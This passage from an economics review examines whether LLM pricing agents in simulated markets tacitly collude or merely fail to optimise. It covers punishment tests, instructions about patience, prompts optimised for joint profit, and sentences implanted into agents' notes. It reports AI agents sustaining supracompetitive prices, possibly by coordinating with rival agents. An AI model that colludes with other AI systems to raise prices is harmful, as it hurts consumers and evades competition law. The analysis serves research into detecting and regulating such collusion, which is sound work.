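In that second case, GPT-4 might still wrongly expect retaliation. The experimenter could repeat the replay and tell the agent that the rival follows a fixed script, as Houser and Kurzban told their participants. A rise in output would suggest that this expectation had held output down, while no change would suggest a failure to optimise.

Another option is to test the agent against a rival that learns but does not collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against many such learners in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The results depend on how well informed the learner is.

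One kind of LLM agent competed for 2,000 periods against each of four standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits and explore for a long time. It earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting, with ten runs per opponent. A simple search rule with no model of the opponent closely reproduced the agent's final prices, so the agent's high share of profit may not reflect skill. The rule keeps most of its recent behaviour, favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones.

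Learners that calculate what every possible price would have earned were much tougher opponents. One of them settled on a price a step or two below the high price of a second kind of LLM agent, and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. The LLM agent held its high price for about 200 periods before abandoning it. It may have been waiting for its rival to raise its price too, or it may have failed to notice what undercutting would earn. Either way, its restraint was unprofitable, and nothing in the controls with GPT-4 suggested this.

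### Replacing the largest firms

Deshpande and Jacobson also replaced some of the agents in their larger markets with best responders. They present this as a model of regulation that requires dominant firms to play best responses. In the five-firm market, they replaced either the largest firm or the two largest, and ran each version three times. The price fell part of the way to Nash with one replacement and came very close with two. In the six-firm market, they ran each version twice. Average prices stayed within 5% of Nash with one replacement and reached the Nash level with two.

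Much of this fall is mechanical. A best responder makes up for part of the output that the others withhold, and so lowers the price even if nobody else changes anything. Suppose that every firm in the five-firm market makes 80% of its Nash output, so that the price is 1.25. If a best responder takes over the largest firm and the other four carry on as before, the price falls to 1.12. If best responders run the two largest firms, it falls to 1.05. (This calculation is not in the paper. It uses the paper's demand curve and unit costs, and assumes full investment.)

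If all the firms were making a fraction f of their Nash output, replacing one of them lowers the price from 1/f to 1/√f. The price in a six-firm market would therefore fall from 1.15 to about 1.07 without any reaction from the language models. The reported price is 1.05 or less, so their reactions would account for only a small further drop, and that figure comes from two runs.

The outputs of the remaining language models are therefore better evidence than the price. In the five-firm market they moved closer to Nash, and the smallest firm stopped producing far above its Nash level. Deshpande and Jacobson take this as a sign that the agents respond to the competitive threat. That may be right, since restricting output makes less sense when the largest firm will not do the same. But a best responder also makes the market steadier and easier to learn, so agents that had been making mistakes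 should improve.

Replacing a firm with a best responder pushes the price down whether the other firms are colluding or confused. It therefore works as a remedy in both cases, but the lower price does little to show which they were.

### Do better optimisers compete harder?

An experimenter can vary the agent's ability instead of its opponent. Better optimisers should charge less if high prices come from error, but not if they come from strategy.

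Some results suggest that learning algorithms fail to compete because of error. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that algorithms that explored more competed harder, as expected if the others had settled too early on a poor choice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a related finding by Asker and co-authors that whether prices become competitive depends on whether the algorithm learns from the profits other prices would have earned. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, pairs of learners with this information reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs in which neither learner had it took a median of 600,000.

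No setting changes only a language model's ability. A newer model also has different training data, different default behaviour and perhaps a different tendency to enter or avoid price wars. Comparing models is still worthwhile, but it requires a separate measure of how well each one can optimise.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Fish and colleagues have the best-known experiment of this kind, and they began with such a measure. Two firms set prices for 300 periods. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

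q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, each of which costs 1 to make. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses many of its customers but not all. The one-period Nash price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

Each agent receives both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its own notes. The prompt gives the unit cost and an upper limit on what customers would pay, but not the demand formula or a previous price to copy. The researchers multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the models tended to choose particular numbers.

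Before the two-firm experiment, five models were each tested as the only seller in a market. A lone seller has nobody to collude with, so this is a control for competence. GPT-4 converged to the monopoly price in all three runs. From period 101 onwards, it captured at least 99% of the available profit in 96% of periods. None of the other four models converged to the monopoly price in any run. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in every run, which shows that a steady price isn't evidence that a model has found the right one.

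GPT-4 also succeeded in all 12 further runs, but in only 6 out of 12 when the researchers erased its notes after every period. Competence therefore depends on the whole setup, including the memory, and not just on the model. These runs are better evidence of GPT-4's ability than the controls in the Cournot market, because the prompt did not contain the answer, but they only test GPT-4 in a market that does not change.

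In the two-firm market, GPT-4 charged supracompetitive prices under both prompts. One prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The first prompt led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level, although some of its prices were above 1.92, where both firms would have gained by charging less.

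The researchers also ran agents with the two prompts against each other. The agent with the first prompt charged more than its rival and earned less, although that prompt was best for two firms together. It also charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its high prices depended partly on the opponent.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 runs with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit per firm was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash equilibrium and 33.75 under monopoly.

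The persistence of high prices counts against simple incompetence, but the profit figure complicates the picture. Two firms that both charged a steady 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, well above 27.2. GPT-5.2's prices must have varied a lot between the firms, between runs or over time, and the unevenness was expensive. In price, the agents were about 70% of the way from Nash to monopoly, but in profit only about 43%. GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt. The newer model therefore kept prices high but got less out of them, which is hardly what we would expect if greater ability simply made collusion smoother. (The memory design had also changed, so the model may not be the only cause.)

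Flat payoffs cannot explain the high price either. When both firms charge 1.79, one could raise its profit by 11%, from 32.5 to about 36, by cutting its price to 1.61 while the other stays at 1.79. An agent as capable as GPT-5.2 should notice a gain of that size. A general inability to set prices is also unlikely, because the slightly older GPT-5 earned 88.6% of the available profit with no rival present in the separate pricing benchmark discussed earlier. The high price could still come from a mistaken fear of price wars or from difficulty in learning about a rival that is also changing.

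### Prompts trained for profit

An agent's instructions can also improve while the model stays the same. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 agents competed in four markets for 30 periods each. A language model then used the records to rewrite both agents' strategic advice. After three rounds, prices were steadier and the two firms' profits were closer to their monopoly levels (p = 0.03). Total profit did not change significantly. The steadier pricing carried over to four new markets.

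The rewriting model gave both agents the same advice, with the aim of increasing their combined profit. Advice to compete would not have served that aim, so high prices could persist even if they began as a mistake. The result shows that agents can follow advice that stabilises high prices, but it is little evidence of what a better optimiser would do on its own behalf.

It would be more informative to improve only one agent's advice, judge the advice by that agent's own profit, and leave the rival unchanged. If the improved agent learned to undercut and earned more, its original restraint was an error. If it tried undercutting but returned to the high price because the rival retaliated, the restraint was worth keeping.

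### Four current models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* compares the cheapest models from four companies in a four-firm version of the market that Fish and colleagues used. With four firms, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods, with reasoning set to the lowest available level.

| Model in all four firms | Share of the gain from Nash to monopoly profit |
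|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

GPT-5 nano earned so little because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, not because it competed. If all four firms charged about 2.70, so many customers would stop buying that each firm would earn roughly what it earns at the Nash price. A single firm that then cut its price to about 1.77 would earn more than six times as much. Such prices are not a sensible strategy under any theory of collusion, so this is a failure to optimise by a current language model, but it would look like extreme collusion if we measured only the price.

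The error is visible because prices in this market can rise above the level that maximises a cartel's profits. In the two-firm Cournot market, the same drift would have raised joint profits in every period, so it would have looked like a success.

Results from the other three models show that the models differ in more than ability. The paper treats all four as roughly equal in capability and attributes the gaps to their dispositions. Assuming equal capability is generous, since prices range from $0.05 per million input tokens for GPT-5 nano to $1.00 for Claude. Letting each model run the market alone first, as Fish and colleagues did with older models, would show how much of the difference comes from skill.

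Mixed markets also test models against different opponents. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members. Markets that included Claude, which tended to lower its price when its rivals did, were less collusive. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling. Within the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The models that did most to raise the price gained least from it, which would not be visible in a run between copies of one model.

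### Able when told to

An agent may be able to find the best response and still not look for it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave Gemini agents the formula for their payoffs and varied the instructions. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round only played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds changed their actions very slowly, and where they ended up depended on their random first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results were unstable and varied a lot between models.

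The agents also had trouble when there were more than two of them and they saw only the sum of everyone's actions. They acted "somewhat erratically" and did not learn to cooperate as they did when they could see each individual action, even though the sum determines the price and is mathematically all they need.

GPT-4's five-firm market had both features, since the prompt left out the number of periods and the agents saw only total output. If GPT-4 is like Gemini in this respect, its departures from Nash in that market are partly due to erratic play. Yao and colleagues do not report how many runs these findings rest on, so the findings are only a reason to check. An easy check would be to tell GPT-4 to maximise only this period's profit, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether output rises to the best response.

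The information an agent sees can matter as much as its instructions. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price per period. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and chose a new set of price probabilities every 25 periods drove prices down to near cost. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Prices stayed high when the only change was replacing single prices with probabilities.

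Prices fell when the language models could not see their rival's prices, which counts against one form of the error explanation. If the models charged high prices because they ignored their rivals, hiding the rival's prices should have changed nothing. We would expect the fall if high prices depend on watching the rival, as collusion does.

The prices that copying leads to also depend on the opponent. In one of the same experiments, an LLM agent faced a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From period 3 onwards, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule always made a sale and kept raising its price, and by period 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. They stayed there, although the agent could have taken the whole market in any period by charging slightly less.

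## Testing for punishment, memory and patience

Genuine collusion depends on what would happen after a deviation, so one test is to force a firm to compete harder for a period, then check whether its rival retaliates and whether the deviation is profitable. Another is to remove the memory or patience that punishment relies on and check whether prices fall. Economists developed both tests for Q-learning algorithms, whose strategies they can read directly and hold fixed.

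### Forcing one firm to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the market that Fish and colleagues later used for language models, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The discount factor was 0.95. After the strategies had stopped changing, the test went as follows:

1. Start from the prices the two algorithms have settled on.
2. Force one of them to charge its one-period best response for a single period.
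3. Let it return to its learned strategy, which its rival has been using throughout.
4. Record both prices until they settle, and compare the deviator's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the deviation.

In more than 95% of cases, the deviation was unprofitable. On average, the rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

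For example, suppose both algorithms have settled on a price of 1.78. Each earns about 32.3 per period, in the units used earlier for this market. If one is forced to cut its price to 1.60, its profit rises to 35.5. In the next period, its rival drops to about 1.54 and the deviator charges slightly more than that, so the deviator earns about 25. Compared with not deviating, it has gained 3.2 in the first period and lost 7.3 in the second, and prices have not yet recovered. (These profits are calculated from the demand formula.) Over the whole episode, deviating reduces discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

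Small price cuts are more revealing, because both algorithms respond by cutting their prices further in the next period. Punishment would explain this, whereas a system that simply drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to do it. The deviator also lowers its own price as soon as it regains control, even though its rival's last price was still high, as if it had learned to expect retaliation. Across learning settings, harsher punishment went with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

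### The same pattern without collusion

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this pattern does not prove collusion. In their counterexample, two firms can charge either a high price (1.92) or a low one (1.47), and both follow these rules:

| Prices last period | Firm 1 now | Firm 2 now |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Low | Low |
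| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an experimenter forces firm 1 to charge the low price once, both firms charge it in the next period and then return to the high price. Firm 1 gains 3.0 and then loses 11.5, so the deviation is unprofitable for any discount factor above 0.27. The two strategies are not an equilibrium, even though this pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Firm 1 never responds to a low price from firm 2, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 36.8 per period instead of 33.75.

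The example is correct, but two further checks would expose it. Forcing firm 2 to deviate would show that nobody punishes it. Comparing firm 2's strategy with the best possible one would show a loss of about 8%, whereas the average loss in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment was 0.2%. A forced deviation is therefore much stronger evidence when the experimenter tries it on each firm and also checks whether any firm could do better with another strategy.

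den Boer and colleagues also object that average prices can hide very different responses in individual sessions. The 95% figure is a partial answer, since it counts individual cases. But it counts unprofitable deviations, not punishments, and a deviator could also lose money through its own bad pricing afterwards. They suggest defining a reward-punishment scheme formally and counting the sessions that satisfy the definition.

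They did such a count in their two-price market, where only two kinds of equilibrium involve punishment. About 43% of 1,000 simulations ended in one of these, 4% ended with both firms always charging the low price, and 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. This is good evidence that Q-learning does not reliably learn to collude in every market. It is weaker evidence about the market with 15 prices, where algorithms that missed an exact equilibrium usually missed it by very little.

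### Punishing price increases

Epivent and Lambin found that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms punish price increases as well as cuts. This is odd for a cartel, because a firm that raises its price sends customers to its rival, giving the rival no obvious reason to retaliate. The algorithms might be reacting to any unfamiliar price, in which case their response to a cut would not be a punishment either.

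Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 paper that algorithms that punish price increases as well as price cuts are still genuinely colluding, since the textbook strategy of punishing any departure forever does the same. They admit that this behaviour is puzzling in algorithms that learn purely by trial and error. Their reply shows that punishing increases is compatible with collusion, but it does not explain why the algorithms learned to do it. Deterrence, however, depends only on how the algorithms respond to price cuts.

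### Two algorithms experimenting at once

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that punishment does not cause the high prices. Early in training, each algorithm learns what its prices earn while its rival is also trying prices at random. These estimates can be far from what the same prices would earn against a rival whose prices have settled. As both algorithms explore less, the wrong estimates persist, and neither learns that it could profit by undercutting the other. On this account, the apparent punishments, like the high prices, are a by-product of the learning process.

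The best reply is that the algorithms lost little from missed opportunities, since they would have lost noticeably more if they had overlooked profitable price cuts. Lambin may still be right about how prices first became high. Algorithms could reach high prices by accident through simultaneous experimentation and end up with strategies that punish deviations. Those strategies would make undercutting unprofitable however they arose.

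If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when the algorithms have no memory and so cannot punish. Lambin reports that prices stay above the competitive level even then. Calvano and colleagues found only a small profit gain without memory, slightly more than their coarse price grid could produce by itself. The grid did not contain the exact Nash price, and rounding it up to the next available price yields about 12% of the gain from Nash to monopoly profit. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring how far prices fall, not only whether they stay above the competitive level.

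### Taking away memory or patience

Calvano and colleagues examined this in their 2023 paper, running 1,000 simulations per setting. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 1 to make, and buyers will pay up to 2. Each firm chooses among 15 prices, and the lowest profitable price is about 1.07. If the algorithms have no memory or a discount factor near zero, the only equilibrium is to price at or just above cost.

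The researchers compared two ways of exploring. Under *random exploration*, an algorithm at first picks prices at random and gradually shifts to the price it estimates to be best. Under *optimistic starting values*, it begins with estimates of what each price will earn that are far too high. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and tries another. It stops exploring when its estimates are in line with what it earns.

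| | Random exploration | Optimistic starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Almost always about 1.07 | Well above cost |
| One-period memory, discount factor near 0 | Competitive | High |
| One-period memory, high discount factor | High, with punishment | – |

The high prices in the right-hand column must be errors. The algorithms update only one estimate at a time, so a low price that did badly early on can keep its poor estimate long after the rival changes its behaviour. Forced deviations led to the same conclusion. The algorithms punished them when they had explored at random and were patient, but not when they had optimistic starting values and either lacked memory or had a discount factor near zero.

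If prices fall to the competitive level in the removal test, the agents can compete, and their earlier restraint depended on whatever the experimenter removed.

The patience test is imperfect even for Q-learning. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor dropped from 0.95 to 0.35, as theory predicts, but then rose slightly as the discount factor fell further. Calvano and colleagues think the rise occurred because the discount factor also affects how quickly new results replace old estimates. Making an algorithm less patient can therefore make it a worse learner.

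### Algorithms that cannot see their rivals

Harrington suggested that, in a simple market like this one, a ban on basing prices on a rival's past prices would prevent collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested this idea with algorithms that could see only their own past prices. They still learned to sustain high prices by punishing themselves. After cutting its price, an algorithm went on to set a costly sequence of prices, which made the original cut unprofitable.

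An experimenter would therefore have to hide the agent's own past choices, as well as the rival, to remove the memory that such a scheme needs.

Courthoud also proposes detecting collusion by retraining one algorithm while its rival's strategy stays fixed, which avoids the need to interpret either strategy. In his preliminary results, the retrained algorithm learned to exploit a colluding rival but found no better strategy against a competitive one. Because regulators could not realistically freeze every other firm's software, he also developed a version that retrains an algorithm on one firm's own recent data.

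The method is less suited to telling genuine from spurious collusion. If two strategies are best responses to each other, retraining cannot improve either one, so a large gain from retraining means that the original strategy was not a best response. A capable enough learner would find no gain against a rival that punishes every otherwise profitable deviation, and the test would not flag the pair as collusive. Courthoud's result fits best with high prices that punishment only partly sustains.

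### How language models respond to a rival's price

Nobody can read a language model's strategy in this way, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment in ordinary play. They regressed each GPT-4 agent's price on its own and its rival's price in the previous period, with a separate baseline for each firm in each run. The data came from periods 101 to 300 of the 21 runs with each prompt.

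| | First prompt (higher prices) | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Effect of rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Under the first prompt, an agent thus charged about 0.01 less after its rival had charged 0.10 less. The effect of the agent's own last price means that such a response fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and note that the scheme is steeper under the prompt that led to higher prices. (The second prompt's coefficient on the rival's price is only marginally significant.)

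But ordinary competition or simple copying would also produce a positive coefficient. In this market, a firm's best response to a price of 1.79 is about 1.61, and to 1.47 it is 1.47. A firm that always played its best response to its rival's last price would therefore produce a coefficient of about 0.4, four times the estimate for the first prompt.

The measured responses are also too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both firms charge 1.79 and one drops to 1.61 for a single period, which earns it an extra 3.5. According to the regression, the rival would lower its own price by about 0.02 in the next period and by less and less after that. If the deviator goes straight back to 1.79, these responses cost it only about 1.9 in total, even without discounting, so the deviation is profitable. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The agents may react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than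 to the small changes that are typical of ordinary play, but testing this would require forcing a deviation.

### Telling a language model to be impatient

A programmer sets a Q-learning algorithm's discount factor as a number in its update rule. A language model has no such setting, so an experimenter can only describe to it how much the future should matter, and the description may have no effect or the wrong one.

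Fish and colleagues added a mild version of this to their second prompt, instructing the agents to maximise profits over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and profits hardly changed either.

This does not show that the agents' restraint is independent of patience, because the instruction fits any discount factor below 1. According to Calvano and colleagues, firms in this market can sustain even the monopoly price with a discount factor of about 0.4 if they punish deviations forever. An agent that followed the instruction perfectly and valued next period's profit at 90% of today's would therefore have had no reason to lower its price.

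Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave their agents an explicit discount factor. They began with a simple model in which firms punish deviations forever but may fail to detect them. Let C be a firm's profit per period under collusion, D its profit in the period when it deviates, N its Nash profit, and ρ the probability that its rival detects the deviation. The firm resists the temptation if its discount factor is at least

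(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

Both firms must meet this condition, so one impatient firm is enough to rule out collusion. The formula also applies to the two-firm Cournot market. If both firms make 90 units, C is 90, D is 97.62 and N is 60. If the rival is certain to notice a deviation, the threshold is 0.20, as found earlier. The threshold rises to 0.50 if the rival notices only one deviation in four, and to 0.72 if it notices one in ten.

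The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano and colleagues' market, with ten runs per condition.

| Pair of agents | Average price | Above Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Both with discount factor 0.95 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One with 0.95, one with 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both with 0.95, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both with discount factor 0 | 1.47 | About 0% |

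These results are the best evidence so far that restraint in language models can respond to incentives. The agents had to learn about demand from experience, but those told to ignore the future still priced almost exactly at the one-period equilibrium, so they were able to find it.

The mixed pair is harder to explain as weakened collusion, since an agent with a discount factor of 0 should not collude at all. Price leadership is a plausible alternative that doesn't require either agent to threaten the other. If the impatient firm always plays its best response, the patient firm earns the most by holding its price at about 1.64, because this leads its rival to charge about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues show in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The impatient agent's price was slightly above its best response, which cost it less than 1% of its profit.

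### When the instruction changes too much

The same experiment gave much stranger results with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 charged 2.31 on average, and two agents with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.05. Neither price makes sense, although the gap between them looks like an even stronger response to patience.

| Discount factor of both agents | Average price | Profit of each at that price | Profit from a one-period best response |
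|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.31 | 23.9 | 50.9 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.3 | 7.9 |

The profit figures come from the demand formula and assume that both firms charge the average price. The patient agents charged well above the monopoly price, so both would have earned more by charging less. The impatient ones charged barely more than cost, although either could have more than tripled its profit immediately by raising its price to about 1.33, as an agent that cares only about today's profit should.

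When Keppo and colleagues told the patient pair to avoid collusion, its average price also dropped to 1.04. The model may treat both instructions as a cue to price aggressively, without working out what either implies for profit. A price drop after an instruction to be impatient is therefore convincing only if the agents end up near the one-period equilibrium, as the DeepSeek agents did.

A separate test would help show whether an instruction about patience works. The experimenter could offer the same agent, with the same instruction and no rival, a series of projects that each cost 10 now and return a known amount next period. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should accept a project that returns 25 and reject one that returns 15. If its choices do not change with the stated discount factor, the instruction is unlikely to have made it impatient in the market either.

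### Removing memory without removing knowledge

Removing the memory of past prices takes more from a language model than from a Q-learning algorithm, which still keeps its estimates of what each price earns. A language model gets its knowledge of the market and of its rival's last move from the same record, so deleting the record removes both. If it then sets high prices, that could be only because it no longer knows what is profitable.

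A better test would give each agent in the Cournot market the full record of past periods in random order, without period numbers or notes from earlier periods. The agent could still work out the demand curve from the prices and total outputs, but it could not tell whether its rival had raised its output in the last period or 100 periods ago. This would rule out punishments that begin right after a deviation and end a few periods later. Shuffling the agent's own outputs along with the rest would also rule out most forms of the self-punishment that Courthoud found. The test would not rule out permanent punishment, because an agent could still respond to a single high output anywhere in the record by raising its own output permanently.

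If output rose to about 150 units when the record was shuffled, this would suggest that restraint depended on the order of events. If output stayed at 90, short-lived punishment could not explain the restraint.

### A forced deviation in the Cournot market

Deshpande and Jacobson's case for collusion lacks a forced deviation, which would be easy to add. The experimenter would take a run in which two GPT-4 agents have both been making about 90 units, save the market record and both agents' notes, and restart the run many times from that point. In half of the copies, the experimenter would force firm A to make its best response of 142 units for one period, leaving the other half alone for comparison. The comparison is needed because a language model can give different answers to identical prompts, and because output may have been about to change anyway.

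In the forced period, A's profit rises from 90 to 97.6 and B's falls from 90 to 56.2. The next table shows what A would earn in the following period if it went back to 90 units.

| B's output in the next period | A's profit in that period | A's total gain or loss over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90.0 | +7.6 |
| 142 | 56.2 | −26.2 |
| 200 | 33.1 | −49.3 |

If B stays at 90, nothing was stopping A from expanding, and A held back either by mistake or because it wrongly expected retaliation. If B jumps to 200, the move is hard to explain except as punishment or a mistake, because the best response in this market is never above 150. If B increases to 142, it may be punishing A, but it may also have copied A or found that 142 units is more profitable.

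Even a response that makes the deviation unprofitable need not be a punishment. The simple learners described earlier, which change their output by 5 units and reverse direction when profit falls, would appear to retaliate. Suppose both have just cut their output from 95 to 90. The experimenter then forces A's output up to 142 while B cuts to 85. B's profit falls, so it starts to expand. If A returns to 90 and stays there, B's profit rises with each step, so it keeps expanding. Within four periods, A has lost more than it gained from the deviation, although B responds only to its own profit.

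A third group of copies would expose this. The experimenter keeps both firms at 90 units and lowers the demand constant from 300 to about 232 for one period, instead of forcing A to expand. B then sees the same price of 1.29 and earns the same 56.2 as after A's deviation, but can tell from total output that A has not expanded. An agent that punishes deviations should respond only when A expands, while one that reacts to a bad period should respond in both cases.

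A's own behaviour after the forced period can also help explain why it had been producing less. Its record now includes a period in which making 142 units raised its profit. If A had produced less only because it had never tried such a high output, it should stay near 142, at least until B responds. If it returns to 90 straight away, the cause could be habit or an expectation of retaliation, and the experimenter would need to vary the threat of retaliation to tell these apart.

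To separate B's response from A's, the experimenter should let A choose freely after the forced period in some copies and hold A's output at 90 units in others. The experimenter should also repeat the test with B as the deviator, since den Boer and colleagues' example shows that only one firm may be punishing. With 20 copies in each group and outputs that vary by about 10 units between copies, a response of 10 units would be about three standard errors from zero, so an increase from 90 to 150 would be easy to detect.

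The results should include the share of copies in which B responded, B's average response, and A's profit over at least 20 periods compared with the unforced copies. Because nobody knows GPT-4's discount factor, it would be best to report the discount factor above which the deviation stops paying. If that value is low in most of the nine runs, and B responds to A's expansion but not to the fall in demand, that would be good evidence that punishment makes restraint worthwhile in this market. If the deviation pays even for a very patient firm, the agents' low output is not genuine collusion, however consistently they maintain it.

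## Using the agents' written reasoning as evidence

A forced deviation can show whether firm B retaliates when firm A expands, but not whether A expected it to. A may have been holding back because it feared retaliation, out of habit, or because it misjudged demand. Q-learning algorithms leave no written reasoning that could help distinguish these explanations, but LLM agents write down observations and plans before each decision, and these may record what they expected.

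### What each explanation would lead an agent to write

Suppose a GPT-4 agent in the Cournot market keeps making 90 units while its rival also makes 90. Its notes might contain any of the following entries, which are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| "If I go to 142 units, the other firm will go back to 150, so I stay at 90." | Genuine collusion, or a mistaken fear of retaliation |
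| "Even if the other firm stays at 90, making more would cut my profit." | Wrong belief about demand |
| "90 units has worked well, so I will stop testing." | Search stopped early |
| "Higher output means lower profit." | Unclear |

Only the rival's behaviour can show whether the fear in the first entry is justified, so reading the agents' reasoning cannot replace forcing a deviation and observing how the rival responds. The last entry could come from an agent that misreads demand or from one that expects retaliation.

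Error explains some of the agents' notes better than strategy does. Fish and colleagues list sample sentences from their pricing agents' plans. In period 40 of one run, an agent called prices of 2.00 to 2.10 the "sweet spot for maximizing profits". Under that market's demand formula, a firm's best response is never above about 1.80, and even a cartel would charge only 1.92. Another agent wrote that a large price cut by its competitor "doesn't significantly affect our sales volume". But if both firms charge 1.79 and one drops to 1.61, the other loses about 30% of its sales. Two sentences out of tens of thousands show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

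### Implanting a plan

Agents that write about price wars may also charge high prices, but this would not show that the writing affects the price. A rival's price cut, for example, could cause both the sentence and the agent's next price. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the text and held everything else about the market fixed:

1. Take a finished run, and pick one agent and one period between 2 and 13.
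2. Restore the run to its state just before that period.
3. Replace the agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another session, and empty its insights file.
4. Let the agent set a price, and compare it with the price it set in that period of the original run.

They call this *implantation*. To find suitable sentences, they split all the plans from their 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences and kept the 239 that mentioned a price war. They then converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to "avoid a price war" or to "start a price war". By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding one. (The method classified all 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of those had been used to build it.)

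They implanted three of these sentences, one at a time, for both agents in all 42 runs and all 12 periods, which gave 3,024 new prices. Then they did the same with four sentences that recommended undercutting the competitor, which gave another 4,032. The table shows the average change in price, on a scale where a unit costs 1 to make. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Implanted text | First prompt (higher prices) | Second prompt | All runs |
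|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid price wars | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The increase of 0.039 is only about 9% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but it comes from a single sentence.

Changing the agent's notes also provides causal evidence. The agent had the same instructions and market history as in the original run, so a systematic difference in price must come from the changed notes. Fish and colleagues compare their result with a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers who favoured undercutting also set lower prices. Researchers cannot reset people and give them a different opinion, so something else, such as cognitive ability, may have caused both the managers' opinions and their prices.

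As Fish and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure changes two things at once, because it also empties the insights file. But both kinds of implant emptied the file, and they moved prices in opposite directions, so the gap of 0.077 between them must come from the sentences. It is less clear how much each sentence contributed. A third implant with neutral text, such as a reminder to keep good records, would help settle that.

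Implants about price wars had a smaller effect under the first prompt, and implants about undercutting had a smaller effect under the second. Fish and colleagues conclude that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them, and that agents with the second were already inclined to undercut. This is plausible, but discarding the original notes could also have contributed to this pattern. If those notes had been keeping prices up under the first prompt and down under the second, removing them would have brought the two groups' prices closer together, whatever replaced the notes.

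### Sorting the rest of the plans

Since so few sentences mention price wars, Fish and colleagues also sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning and compared how often each prompt produced each cluster. Plans written under the first prompt contained relatively more sentences about keeping prices within a profitable range and reacting to the competitor, while those written under the second contained relatively more about exploring and undercutting.

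The differences in the agents' written reasoning match the prices, but they aren't evidence for collusion over error. An agent would write "Stay in the range that has been profitable" whether it was maintaining a collusive price or had stopped searching too early. One of the clusters is about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way of doing, so at least some of the text is generic business advice rather than reasoning about this market.

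### Why the implants do not reveal an equilibrium

An agent has worked out a collusive equilibrium only if it expects retaliation, compares the loss from it with the gain from undercutting, and holds its price for that reason. The implanted sentences supplied much of this reasoning. All three contain advice, such as to avoid drastic price cuts, and an agent can follow advice without understanding why it is good. The warnings also came from other sessions, so they were not based on this rival's behaviour. The agents still raised their prices, as one would expect if language models are prone to a mistaken fear of price wars.

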